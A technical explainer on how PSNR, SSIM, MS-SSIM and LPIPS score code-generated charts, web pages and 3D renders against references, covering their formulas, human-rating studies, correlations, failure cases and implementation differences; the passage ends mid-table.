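# Scoring generated images with SSIM and LPIPS: what the metrics measure and where they mislead

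## How is a picture made by a language model scored against a reference?

SSIM (structural similarity index) and LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) are formulas that measure how alike two images are with a single number. Both come from work on damaged photographs, which usually compares a compressed, blurred or noisy copy with the clean original. Researchers now also apply them to pictures that language models make by writing code, such as charts, web pages, technical drawings and 3D scenes. The procedure looks the same in both cases. Someone supplies a reference image, which counts as correct, and a program measures how far the new picture is from it.

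A formula that scores an image by comparing it with a reference is a full-reference metric. The textbook chapter *Image metrics* contrasts it with a no-reference metric, which takes only one image and relies on a built-in model of what undamaged photographs look like. Phones use no-reference metrics to discard blurred shots. These metrics would be little help with a bar chart of last year's sales, because a chart can show the wrong figures and still be a sharp, undamaged image.

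### From the prompt to the saved picture

ChatVis (Peterka, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) follows a typical chain of steps. It is an assistant for ParaView, a program that scientists use to turn simulation data into 3D pictures. The user types what the picture should show, and a language model (GPT-4o in this case) rewrites the request as a list of ParaView operations, such as loading a file, applying a filter or saving a screenshot. ChatVis looks up documentation and code examples for each operation, and the model uses them to write a Python script, which ParaView runs. If the script crashes, a small tool extracts the error messages from the log and sends them to the model, which revises the script, and ParaView runs it again. Once a version runs without errors, ChatVis saves a screenshot, and the metrics compare it with the reference.

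Two scripts can differ in nearly every line and still draw the same picture. When Peterka and colleagues compared the scripts as well as the images, the code comparisons disagreed with the image metrics, and the image metrics came closer to the researchers' own judgment of which results were right.

Other tasks start from an image instead of a prompt. *From Pixel to Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FigCodeBench, a set of 6,194 scientific figures with the code that drew them. A model is given a figure and has to write code that reproduces it in Python, Matlab, R or LaTeX. The benchmark runs every script in a sealed environment with fixed library versions, random seeds, fonts and resolution, because a substituted font changes pixels just as a model's mistake does, and the two can't be distinguished from the score alone.

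For 3D scenes, the score also depends on the camera position. In *Thinking in Blender* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a model rebuilds a scene from one image by repeatedly calling Blender, a 3D graphics program. The model writes code, renders the result, inspects it and revises, working first on shapes and later on materials, arrangement and lighting. Where a correct 3D model of the scene exists, the researchers align the rebuilt objects with it and render them from the reference camera, so that a wrong guess about the camera position doesn't count as an error in the objects.

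The evaluator first has to bring both pictures to the same width and height, because PSNR and SSIM compare each position in one image with the same position in the other. Suppose the reference measures 1000 by 600 pixels and the model's script saved a picture of 640 by 480. Stretching the smaller picture to fit turns circles into ellipses, and the interpolation blurs a thin black line into a wider grey one. Scaling it evenly and padding the sides with white preserves the shapes but moves the axes. Either choice changes the score for reasons unrelated to the data in the chart, and two laboratories that choose differently will get different scores from the same pair of files.

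### PSNR, and which way the scores run

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the oldest of the common scores. It is calculated from the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in the two images.

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (I − J)²

Here I and J are the pixel values of the two images and N is the number of values. PSNR puts this error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

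PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. A higher PSNR is better. It is infinite for identical images and 0 for a picture that is wrong by the full range at every pixel. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside small windows. Higher is again better, and identical images score 1. LPIPS measures the distance between the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, so lower is better and identical images score 0.

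PSNR can rate a chart with no curve above one that has its curve in place. For example, if the reference is a white chart with one black curve covering half a percent of the pixels, a copy that has lost the curve has a PSNR of 23.0 decibels. A copy that keeps the curve but has a very pale grey background, 20 levels below white, has a lower PSNR of 22.1 decibels.

### Three meanings of "similar"

Calling two pictures similar can mean that their pixels are nearly equal, that nobody could see a difference, or that both show the same thing. Scoring a picture that a model draws from scratch forces a choice between these meanings. Scoring a damaged photograph seldom does, because the damaged copy still shows the same face or street.

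PSNR measures pixel equality by arithmetic. Whether a difference is visible depends on the eye, and *Image metrics* describes formulas called visible differences predictors, which estimate the probability that a person would notice the change at each pixel. They discount detail too fine for the eye to resolve and errors masked by busy texture. The remaining kind of match is visual correspondence, the degree to which a person would say that two pictures show the same content, data, layout and view.

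Two images can differ in their pixels, in how they look, and in what they mean, and a large difference in one can come with little or none in another. Saving a chart as a high-quality JPEG changes many pixels, but nobody can see the difference. Redrawing it in another typeface and palette visibly changes it but leaves the data the same. Swapping two names in the legend changes only a few hundred pixels, but readers will then attribute those two curves to the wrong companies.

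A generated figure can differ greatly from its reference in pixel values and still look to a judge like much the same chart. In FigCodeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest PSNR of 24 models on the Python figures, at 13.4 decibels, or about 14 after correcting for scripts that failed to run. *Image metrics* gives 30 to 40 decibels as a decent range for compression and denoising. At 14 decibels, the typical pixel is off by about a fifth of the full range from black to white, which would ruin a photograph. But Chen and colleagues also had three multimodal language models grade each figure beside its reference, and the same Gemini figures averaged 84 out of 100.

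### How researchers collect human judgement

To test whether a metric tracks any of these meanings, researchers need people's opinions, and how they ask for them determines which meaning they learn about.

On a rating scale, each rater gives a picture a grade, say from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, and the average over raters is the mean opinion score. A known weakness is that raters use the scale differently, so one may give a 70 to a picture that another gives an 85. Grades also depend a good deal on the instructions. Asking "How good is this image?" encourages raters to judge sharpness, while asking them to grade the data and the labels separately gets closer to measuring visual correspondence. The coarsest version is a yes-or-no verdict. *TriGeoBench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where models redraw school geometry figures in the drawing language TikZ, has raters accept a figure only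 if it keeps the key objects, labels, geometric relations and visual structure that the problem needs.

A forced-choice test avoids this. The rater sees a reference and two candidates and picks the candidate closer to the reference. Raters don't need a shared scale, and they find the task easy. But the result only ranks the two candidates, so the winner may be almost perfect or still a poor match. The number of pairings also grows quickly with the number of models, and comparing 24 models on a single figure takes 276.

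In a just-noticeable-difference test, a rater sees an original and an altered copy and says whether they are the same. The experimenter varies the size of the alteration to find the point where people begin to notice it, often defined as where half of them do. The test works well for measuring visibility but poorly for charts that a model has redrawn from scratch. Almost all of these differ visibly from the original, and the test doesn't measure whether the difference matters.

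People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any metric can be expected to match their judgments. *Code2Figure* (2026) evaluated diagrams that five systems had generated for 11 papers. Pairs of human raters agreed on about 84% of items when judging faithfulness to the code and on 78% when judging visual quality. A metric that matched a rater on 78% of the visual-quality items would do as well as a second person. Two people answering at random will sometimes agree, so statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement expected by chance.

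### Correlation over models and over pictures

Benchmarks use three correlation coefficients, each on a scale from −1 to 1, to measure how well metric scores agree with human ratings of the same pictures.

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one plots the scores x against the ratings y:

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman's ρ first replaces every value by its rank and then applies the same formula, so only the order counts. A metric whose scores all bunch up between 0.90 and 0.99 can have a perfect Spearman correlation and a mediocre Pearson one. Kendall's τ goes through all pairs of items and counts those that metric and raters put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties,

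τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's on the same data, so the two are not directly comparable. For PSNR and the model judges' grades on Python figures, Chen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.77 and a Kendall correlation of 0.57. The 24 models form 276 pairs, and a Kendall correlation of 0.57 means that the two measures agree on the order of about 217 pairs and disagree on 59. For LPIPS, the Spearman correlation is −0.74, which also indicates agreement with the judges because LPIPS falls as pictures get closer to the reference. These correlations partly reflect which models' code works, because a script that fails to run lowers both a model's image scores and its judges' grades.

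These are system-level correlations, where each data point is one model's average score. A sample-level correlation uses individual pictures instead, and the two can differ greatly. In the invented numbers below, each cell gives the raters' grade out of 100, then SSIM.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 / 0.70 | 40 / 0.90 | 65 / 0.45 |
| 2 | 35 / 0.95 | 90 / 0.60 | 60 / 0.55 |
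| 3 | 80 / 0.75 | 50 / 0.60 | 25 / 0.80 |
| Average | 70 / 0.80 | 60 / 0.70 | 50 / 0.60 |

Pearson's correlation is exactly 1 over the three averages but −0.49 over the nine pictures, and in every task the picture with the highest SSIM is the one the raters liked least. The errors on individual pictures cancel out in the averages. Real data will rarely show such an extreme reversal, and three models are far too few to establish anything, but averaging can hide errors in the same way in other datasets. A metric with a good system-level correlation may be fine for ordering a leaderboard, but picking the best of several drafts, or rewarding a model for one particular picture during training, requires the sample-level figure.

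### Where SSIM and LPIPS are in use

SSIM and LPIPS are appealing partly because they take little compute and return the same score every time for the same pair of images. On FigCodeBench, Chen and colleagues apply both, along with PSNR and a colour-difference formula, to figures in all four languages, including 3,477 TikZ drawings. Wang and colleagues use SSIM but not LPIPS for their TikZ figures. He and colleagues report both for Blender scenes, along with four other measures. *Charts Are Not Images* (2025) applies both to charts that image generators have edited without code. Few of these benchmarks rely on the two scores alone. For instance, *SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines image metrics with model judges, code checkers and rule-based tests on 108 scientific visualisation tasks.

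*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code for visual output, is the best overview for web pages and vector graphics. It names StarVector, RLRF and RoboSVG as benchmarks for SVG, the web's vector format, that use perceptual measures such as SSIM and LPIPS. For the ten static web-page benchmarks, its table lists SSIM for three and LPIPS for none. Two of those three, Vision2UI and WebCode2M, are successive releases of one dataset, so the count slightly overstates how widely SSIM is used.

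That last detail comes from *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026), in which Zhang, Wu and colleagues reviewed 150 systems that turn screenshots, sketches and software diagrams into working code. They sorted the evaluation methods into five families, each with a weakness. SSIM belongs to the visual-fidelity family, which compares a rendering with the input image but doesn't measure the code's structure or maintainability. Two pages can look identical even if one has clean code and the other has code that is very hard to revise. Tests that execute the code can pass a page that looks wrong. Comparisons of code structure penalise valid code that differs from the reference, tests of behaviour need special software to operate the page, and judges' verdicts are hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues add that most published results come from teams testing their own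 systems on their own benchmarks, so scores are rarely comparable between papers.

Their survey deliberately excludes charts, SVG and TikZ, and for a chart the code is often not the main concern. *Beyond NL2Code* is more relevant to charts. A chart encodes data and calculations in marks, scales, axes and legends, so it can look plausible while plotting the wrong values or grouping them wrongly. The survey also cites a web benchmark, IWR-Bench, on which models scored 64% for visual fidelity but only 24% for whether the page's interactive functions worked. A broken button looks the same in a screenshot as a working one. A chart bar of the wrong height does change the image, but it may affect very few pixels.

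## What does SSIM measure?

PSNR depends only on the total squared error, so two damaged copies of a photograph can have the same PSNR even if one looks fine and the other looks ruined. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* to tell such copies apart. They altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each change until the mean squared error was about 210, a PSNR of 24.9 decibels. Shifting the whole picture's brightness or stretching its contrast left it looking good, while blurring and JPEG compression destroyed detail. SSIM was 0.99 for the brightness shift, 0.92 for the contrast stretch, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for the blur and 0.69 for the JPEG compression.

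SSIM is based on reasoning about how light forms an image. The brightness of a surface is the product of the light falling on it and the share it reflects, but the shape of an object doesn't depend on the lighting. Wang and colleagues assumed that human vision is adapted to extract this structure, so a measure that separates structure from brightness and contrast should come close to perceived quality. A contrast stretch is almost fully reversible, but a strong blur permanently removes detail.

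This argument is weaker for images that visualise data. A heat map encodes values as colour or brightness, so a uniformly lighter map may show different values even though its structure, in this sense, is unchanged.

### The formula

SSIM compares small windows. At each position, a program takes the same window from both images and calculates the mean grey levels μ₁ and μ₂, the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the covariance σ₁₂. The covariance is positive if the pixels that are brighter than average in one window tend to be brighter than average in the other. Three factors then compare luminance (l), contrast (c) and structure (s):

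l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The luminance factor is 1 when the two means are equal, and the contrast factor is 1 when the two standard deviations are equal. The structure factor, apart from its constant, is Pearson's correlation between the two images' pixels in the window.

The constants prevent division by zero. C₁ is (0.01 · L)² and C₂ is (0.03 · L)², where L is the range of pixel values. For 8-bit images L is 255, so C₁ is about 6.5 and C₂ is about 58.5. C₃ is half of C₂. Wang and colleagues call the choice of 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and report that other values made little difference in their tests. SSIM's forerunner, which Wang and Bovik published in *A Universal Image Quality Index* (2002), had no constants and gave unstable results in nearly flat regions.

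Multiplying the three factors gives the usual form:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The original window is 11 by 11 pixels. Its weights follow a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so a pixel three steps from the centre counts about 14% as much as the central one. The window moves across the image one pixel at a time, producing a map of local scores. The SSIM of the image is the plain average of that map.

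A little algebra shows how close SSIM is to the squared error it was meant to replace:

1 − l = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

1 − c·s = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

The two numerators add up to the mean squared error of the window. SSIM divides the first by the window's brightness and the second by its contrast, so an error of a given size lowers the score less in bright or high-contrast areas. Dosselmann and Yang compared SSIM without its constants to squared error over the same windows, and found that one predicted the other with an R² between 0.93 and 1.0.

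### Why a score can be negative

If one window is bright where the other is dark, their covariance is negative, and so is the structure factor. For example, two windows that are each half black and half white, with the sides swapped, have the same means and contrasts but an SSIM of −0.996. If a model renders a web page in white on black instead of black on white, windows containing text get negative scores, and blank windows score close to 0.

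The average SSIM over a whole image is rarely negative, but Wang and colleagues deliberately produced an image with a negative average. They started from a noisy picture with an SSIM of 0.30 and changed its pixels step by step to raise or lower the score, while holding the squared error fixed. The highest score they reached was 0.93, and the lowest was −0.54. In the lowest-scoring picture, some patches had their light and dark areas reversed.

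Image size also affects SSIM. In *Understanding SSIM* (2020), Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a smooth ramp from black to white with its mirror image. The structure factor for the same pair was 0.86 at 256 by 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 by 64 and −0.90 at 16 by 16. At the largest size, the grey level changes by only about one step per pixel, so the variance within a window is about 2. This is far below the constant C₃ of 29, which pulls the factor towards 1. Shrinking the image makes the ramp steeper and raises the variance, so the constant has less effect and the factor moves towards the actual correlation, which is negative.

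### Several scales at once

A fixed 11-pixel window covers a whole word in a small screenshot but only part of a letter in a large one. Whether people notice a flaw also depends on the screen's resolution and their distance from it. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik (2003), in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, therefore compared images at five sizes. Their method, MS-SSIM, repeatedly smooths both images and halves their width and height. It compares contrast and structure at every size but luminance only at the smallest, then multiplies the results, each raised to its own power.

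The exponents are 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333, from the full-size image to the smallest. They come from an experiment with eight people, one of whom was an author. For each of ten small pictures, the researchers made 60 damaged versions, with 12 strengths of distortion at each of the five scales. Each person chose one version per scale so that all five looked equally bad. Damage at the finest scale mattered little, so its exponent is small.

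This is a drawback for charts and drawings. If errors in thin lines and small labels cut the contrast and structure term to 0.1 at full size, but it stays at 1 at the other four sizes, MS-SSIM is still 0.90. The same fall at only the third size would reduce it to 0.50. The method also needs fairly large pictures, since a 128 by 128 pixel thumbnail shrinks to 8 by 8 at the fifth size, which is smaller than the window.

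### Ten grey levels in the dark

The luminance factor is easiest to follow in a window of uniform grey. Both standard deviations are then zero, so contrast and structure equal 1 and only luminance counts. If the reference has level 10 and the generated picture has level 20,

SSIM = (2 · 10 · 20 + 6.5) / (10² + 20² + 6.5) = 406.5 / 506.5 ≈ 0.80

With levels of 210 and 220,

SSIM = (2 · 210 · 220 + 6.5) / (210² + 220² + 6.5) = 92,406.5 / 92,506.5 ≈ 0.999

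The same difference of ten levels lowers the score about 180 times as much in the dark window as in the bright one.

Wang and colleagues justify this with Weber's law, according to which the smallest brightness change people notice is roughly proportional to the background brightness. Going from 10 to 20 doubles the level, while going from 210 to 220 raises it by only 5%. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller object that Weber's law applies to a spot seen against its surroundings in the same picture, not to a comparison between two pictures. Pixel values in ordinary image files also aren't proportional to the light a screen emits. On a standard screen, pixels at levels 10 and 20 emit about 0.3% and 0.7% of the light of a white pixel, a difference that reflections in a lit room can easily hide.

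SSIM's scores for dark images are hard to defend as a model of sight. A black image compared with one at grey level 2 scores about 0.62, though most people would struggle to tell them apart. Compared with level 26, it scores about 0.01, and every lighter grey scores lower, so 90% of the grey range falls in the bottom hundredth of the scale. In another test pair, the moon's surface changed visibly in brightness, and a barely readable line of text appeared in the black sky. The SSIM map showed a larger error for the text.

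The background colour can therefore determine a rendered picture's SSIM score. When a chart's white background turns pale grey (level 235), the blank windows still score 0.997, although the same change lowered PSNR more than losing the curve did. When a 3D scene's black background is at level 5 instead of 0, every blank window drops to 0.21.

### Colour, edges and undefined values

The 2004 formula applies to grey images, and many programs convert colour pictures to grey first, typically with the weights 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. Different colours can become the same grey. Pure red (255, 0, 0) and a medium green (0, 130, 0) both become level 76, so swapping these two colours in a chart can still give a perfect score of 1. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found the same effect in a photograph from a public test set. A door and its window shutters had visibly changed colour,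 but the SSIM map showed almost no difference. They advise against using SSIM on colour images.

High-contrast edges also hide errors. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared two versions of a ray-traced scene. Ray-traced images are grainy until the program has traced enough light paths. The grain was equally strong everywhere, yet the SSIM map showed high similarity in a wide band around every sharp edge, because SSIM divides by the contrast within each window. Random grain with a standard deviation of 10 gives a flat grey window a score of about 0.37. If an edge crosses the window and raises its standard deviation to 100, the same grain gives a score of 0.995.

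Faint, regular patterns cause the opposite error. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller added 6 grey levels to alternate pixels in a portrait of Einstein and subtracted 6 from the rest, in a chessboard pattern. They made a second copy with the pattern reversed. At normal size the two copies look alike, but SSIM scored them as very different, with negative scores in many windows. On a flat mid-grey area, the formula gives about −0.10. Some programs use similar patterns, called dithering, to draw shades when a file format has few colours.

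The undefined values come from a more general form of SSIM, in which each factor has its own exponent. In the standard form all the exponents are 1, so a negative structure factor causes no problem. But a negative number raised to a power such as 0.2856 isn't a real number, and most programming languages return an error value for it. MS-SSIM uses such exponents, so a program has to replace the negative values, for instance with 0, or risk losing the whole image's score.

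Nilsson and Akenine-Möller conclude that SSIM doesn't follow the properties of human vision, which they find unsurprising because the original work did not state that as a goal. By the original work they mean the 2002 index, whose abstract says that "no human visual system model is explicitly employed". That is a poor description of the 2004 paper, in which Wang and colleagues begin with an assumption about what human vision is for and defend two of SSIM's three factors with known properties of the eye. They did avoid simulating the early stages of vision step by step, which most earlier quality models did.

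The critique's mathematical results are exact, but its claims about visibility are based on how the images looked to the two authors on a calibrated monitor. They collected no ratings and chose their examples to expose failures, so the examples don't show how often SSIM goes wrong on ordinary pictures. They recommend a replacement called FLIP, which they helped to develop.

### The evidence from rated photographs

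SSIM became a standard because its scores agreed with people's ratings of damaged photographs. The 2004 test used 344 pictures, made by compressing 29 colour photographs to different degrees with JPEG or its successor JPEG2000. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male students, rated each picture on a continuous scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". The researchers fitted a curve from metric scores to ratings before calculating Pearson's correlation. *Structural Similarity Based Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and Sheikh, 2005) reports that for JPEG pictures, the correlation with ratings was 0.904 for PSNR and 0.978 for SSIM. For JPEG2000, it was 0.910 and 0.958. The average error in predicting a JPEG picture's rating was 6.8 points on a scale of 100 with PSNR and 3.3 with SSIM.

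These are sample-level correlations, so they aren't inflated by averaging. But PSNR was already above 0.9, and SSIM's lead over better rivals depended on the researchers halving the width and height of every picture before calculating it. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik tested the same 344 pictures at several sizes. At full size, SSIM had a Spearman correlation of 0.945, slightly below the 0.947 of the Sarnoff model, a commercial simulation of early vision. SSIM reached 0.959 at half size, and MS-SSIM reached 0.966.

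*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) later tested versions of SSIM on two public collections that covered more kinds of damage. LIVE has 982 pictures with compression, blur, white noise or transmission errors, and most versions had Spearman correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 with human ratings on it. TID2013 has 3,000 pictures with 24 kinds of distortion, including changes in contrast, brightness and colour saturation, and correlations there ranged from 0.605 to 0.755. On the compressed pictures in TID2013 alone, the best version reached 0.947, so the other distortions account for the drop.

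Nilsson and Akenine-Möller's examples are compatible with these figures. Compression and noise mostly damage texture and detail across a picture, and the contrast and structure factors respond to that damage. Large areas of black, pairs of colours with the same grey value and regular dithering are uncommon in compressed photographs but common in charts, web pages and 3D renderings. The damaged copies in both collections also have their objects in the right places. A high correlation on LIVE is therefore good evidence that SSIM can rank JPEG settings, but much weaker evidence that it can score a chart that a model has drawn from scratch.

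### One name, a dozen programs

Two laboratories can both report "SSIM" scores but calculate them differently. Venkataramanan and colleagues, who included one of SSIM's inventors, called it a "bendable ruler". They ran a dozen public implementations from around the start of 2021 with their default settings at the time. The table shows the Spearman correlations for six of them on the two photograph collections.

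| Implementation | Window | Shrinks large images first | At the borders | LIVE | TID2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 8×8 square, every fourth pixel | no | full windows only | 0.931 | 0.658 |
| LIBVMAF | 11×11 Gaussian | yes | full windows only | 0.946 | 0.755 |
| scikit-video | Gaussian | yes | pads with zeros | 0.950 | 0.742 |
| scikit-image | Gaussian | no | mirrors the image | 0.925 | 0.628 |
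| TensorFlow | Gaussian | no | full windows only | 0.925 | 0.628 |
| MATLAB | Gaussian | no | full windows only | 0.848 | 0.624 |

Shrinking the images had the clearest effect. LIBVMAF and scikit-video reduce large pictures until the shorter side is roughly 256 pixels, and Venkataramanan and colleagues attribute the two tools' lead to this step. But the usual rules for choosing the reduction factor make it jump between similar image sizes. One rule divides the height by 256 and rounds up, so a picture 510 pixels high shrinks by a factor of two and one 520 pixels high by a factor of three. The gain on photographs also may not carry over to charts. Averaging blocks of two by two pixels turns a black line one pixel wide into a mid-grey one, and small axis labels may become unreadable before the comparison starts.

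Border handling seems to matter little for photographs, since scikit-image and TensorFlow handle borders differently but have the same correlations. MATLAB's correlation on LIVE is much lower than TensorFlow's, even though their entries in the table match and both use an 11 by 11 pixel window by default. Some of the difference must come from details not covered here.

The window had a smaller effect. To the researchers' surprise, plain square windows did at least as well as Gaussian ones, and are faster to compute. Widths of 15 to 20 pixels worked well on the photograph collections as a whole, and 7 to 15 on compressed pictures. Moving the window five pixels at a time instead of one barely changed the correlations and made the calculation about 25 times faster.

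FFmpeg and the video codec Daala offer a colour version of SSIM that takes a weighted sum, with 0.8 for the brightness channel and 0.1 for each of two colour channels. A picture with the right brightness therefore still gets 0.8 when both colour channels score 0. On TID2013, FFmpeg's weighting raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.634 for plain grey SSIM to 0.678, and a version that treats each pixel's three colour values as a single quantity reached 0.756. When Venkataramanan and colleagues tuned the colour channels' weights, the best value was −0.3, so a closer match in colour lowered the score. That may suit the ratings in their collections, but it would make no sense for a chart with a colour-coded legend.

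The last choice is how to turn the map of local scores into one number, a step called pooling. A plain average can hide severe damage in a small area. Wang and Simoncelli (2004), in *Stimulus Synthesis for Efficient Evaluation and Refinement of Perceptual Image Quality Metrics*, showed this by searching for images with the same SSIM but very different squared errors. Some of these images had patches so distorted that the whole image looked poor. To address this, they gave more weight to windows with more contrast, which would also reduce the influence of a chart's blank background.

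Venkataramanan and colleagues recommend dividing the standard deviation of the map by its mean instead. This raised the correlation on TID2013 from 0.659 to 0.718 and barely changed it on LIVE. Unlike in ordinary SSIM, lower scores mean greater similarity, and identical images score 0. The method also can't distinguish between blank images of different brightness. When a blank image at level 10 is compared with one at level 20, every window scores 0.80, so the standard deviation and the final score are both 0.

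A wrong setting for L, the range of pixel values, can distort the score more than any of these choices. Many programs store pixels as numbers from 0 to 1, in which case L should be 1. Leaving it at 255 makes the constants much larger than the pixel values, so a completely black image compared with a completely white one scores 0.87 instead of 0.0001.

To make an SSIM score reproducible, a paper has to name the library and its version and say whether the score is single-scale or multi-scale. It also has to give the value of L, the window's size and shape, the step between windows, the colour conversion, any resizing, the border treatment and the pooling method. Publishing the scoring script with both sets of images would supply most of these details.

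## What does LPIPS measure?

SSIM works directly on grey levels, whereas LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network that learned to recognise objects in photographs and compares the network's internal responses. By 2018, researchers were using distances of this kind to train image generators, but they didn't know how well the distances matched human perception. Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements to find out (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, 2018). They adjusted the distances to fit those judgements and called the result LPIPS.

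### From two pictures to one distance

Each layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. The responses of one filter form a channel. Early filters typically react to edges and spots of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as textures and parts of objects. The network learns these filters while it is trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs.

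LPIPS runs the same network on both pictures and keeps the responses from several layers. At each position in a layer, the responses form a list of numbers, one per channel. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Divide each list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that every list has length 1.
2. Subtract one picture's list from the other's at the same position.
3. Multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's weight.
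4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over all positions in the layer.
6. Add up the averages of the layers.

As a formula:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₚ − ŷₗₚ)‖²

Here l indexes the layers and p indexes the Nₗ positions in layer l. The lists x̂ₗₚ and ŷₗₚ are the two pictures' responses after step 1, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

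For example, a layer might have two positions and two channels, with channel weights of 1 and 0.5. The reference image has the responses (3, 4) at both positions, and the generated image has (4, 3) at the first and (6, 8) at the second. At the first position, both vectors have length 5, so dividing by their length gives (0.6, 0.8) for the reference and (0.8, 0.6) for the generated image. The differences are −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying by the weights gives −0.2 and 0.1, and the squares of these add up to 0.05. At the second position, (6, 8) has length 10 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), the same as the reference, so the difference is 0. The average over the two positions is 0.025. If a second layer contributes 0.010, the LPIPS distance is 0.035.

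At the second position, both filters responded twice as strongly to the generated picture, but the distance is still 0 because step 1 keeps only the proportions between channels. If all the weights are 1, each position contributes twice the cosine distance between the two lists.

The weights are learned from the human judgements. Zhang and colleagues didn't allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a feature should never make two images count as more similar. In the AlexNet version, training set about half of the 1,152 weights to zero, including 80% of those in the first layer and 28% of those in the last. As a result, only 13 of the 64 channels in the first layer affect the score.

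### AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet

The network that supplies the features is called the backbone, and LPIPS comes with three: SqueezeNet (2.8 megabytes), AlexNet (9.1) and VGG (58.9). The backbone determines which patterns the metric responds to, how finely it samples the picture and how long the calculation takes. AlexNet's first layer, for instance, applies its filters at every fourth pixel. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels gives 15 by 15 positions in that layer and 3 by 3 in the last layers.

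On the judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected, the three versions perform almost equally well, at 69.8% for AlexNet, 69.2% for VGG and 70.0% for SqueezeNet. But their scores are not comparable. A distance of 0.25 with AlexNet has no fixed relation to a distance of 0.25 with VGG, because the two add up different channels from different layers with different weights. Training doesn't give them a common unit either. It uses a small extra network that takes the distances of two candidates from a reference and predicts which one people will choose, and this network could adapt if every distance were ten times larger. Readers therefore can't compare LPIPS scores from two papers that use different backbones to determine whose images are closer to the reference.

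LPIPS scores also depend on the network and software version used. The package page, PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, describes AlexNet as the default and the best choice for scoring, and VGG as closer to the traditional choice for training other models. It also asks authors to state the version they used. One reason is that version 0.0 had a normalisation bug, according to *lpips arch*, part of the documentation for another implementation, IQA-PyTorch.

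A third implementation, described in Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, expects pixel values from −1 to 1 by default. As with SSIM, pixels stored from 0 to 1 can cause errors. If they are passed in unconverted, the network receives black as mid-grey and every picture at half its contrast. A range check won't catch the mistake, because values from 0 to 1 also lie within the expected range.

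The best backbone for images other than photographs is less clear. *UltraPIPS* (2026), a study of ultrasound images, finds no consensus on how much the backbone matters. It cites earlier work on MRI scans in which backbones trained on medical images did no better than those trained on ImageNet. So training a backbone on charts might not improve LPIPS for charts.

### Half a million judgements of small patches

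The judgements form a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). Most come from a forced-choice test in which the reference is a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph and the candidates are two altered versions of it. Each choice took about three seconds. Zhang and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To check that people were paying attention, they mixed in pairs with an obvious answer, and about 90% of the workers got at least 14 of 15 right.

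The alterations fall into three groups:

- Traditional distortions include changes in brightness, contrast and colour, as well as noise, blur, JPEG compression, shifts and warps. There are 20 single distortions and 308 combinations of them.
- Network distortions come from 96 small neural networks, which the researchers trained briefly on tasks such as removing noise or adding colour, so that their outputs would contain typical flaws.
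- Real algorithm outputs come from published programs that enlarge photographs (super-resolution), sharpen blurred video, colour black-and-white pictures or create extra frames between two video frames.

The training set has about 151,000 triplets of traditional and network distortions, with two judgements each. The test sets have 9,400 triplets of these distortions and 26,900 of real outputs, which don't appear in the training set. Each test triplet has five judgements.

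A forced choice leaves people free to decide what "closer" means, so one person may attend to colour and another to sharpness. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a just-noticeable-difference test, where each question has a correct answer. They showed the original and the altered patch for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and collected three answers for each of 9,600 pairs. Metrics that did well on one test tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.93), so the forced choices don't seem to depend heavily on personal taste.

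### 63, 70 and 74 percent

On the forced-choice test, a metric's score is the share of votes that match its choice. If four people prefer the left patch and one prefers the right, picking left scores 0.8 and picking right scores 0.2. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table shows the results as percentages, using the AlexNet version of LPIPS.

| Test set | Squared error | SSIM | LPIPS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
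| Traditional distortions | 59.9 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 80.8 |
| Network distortions | 77.8 | 79.1 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
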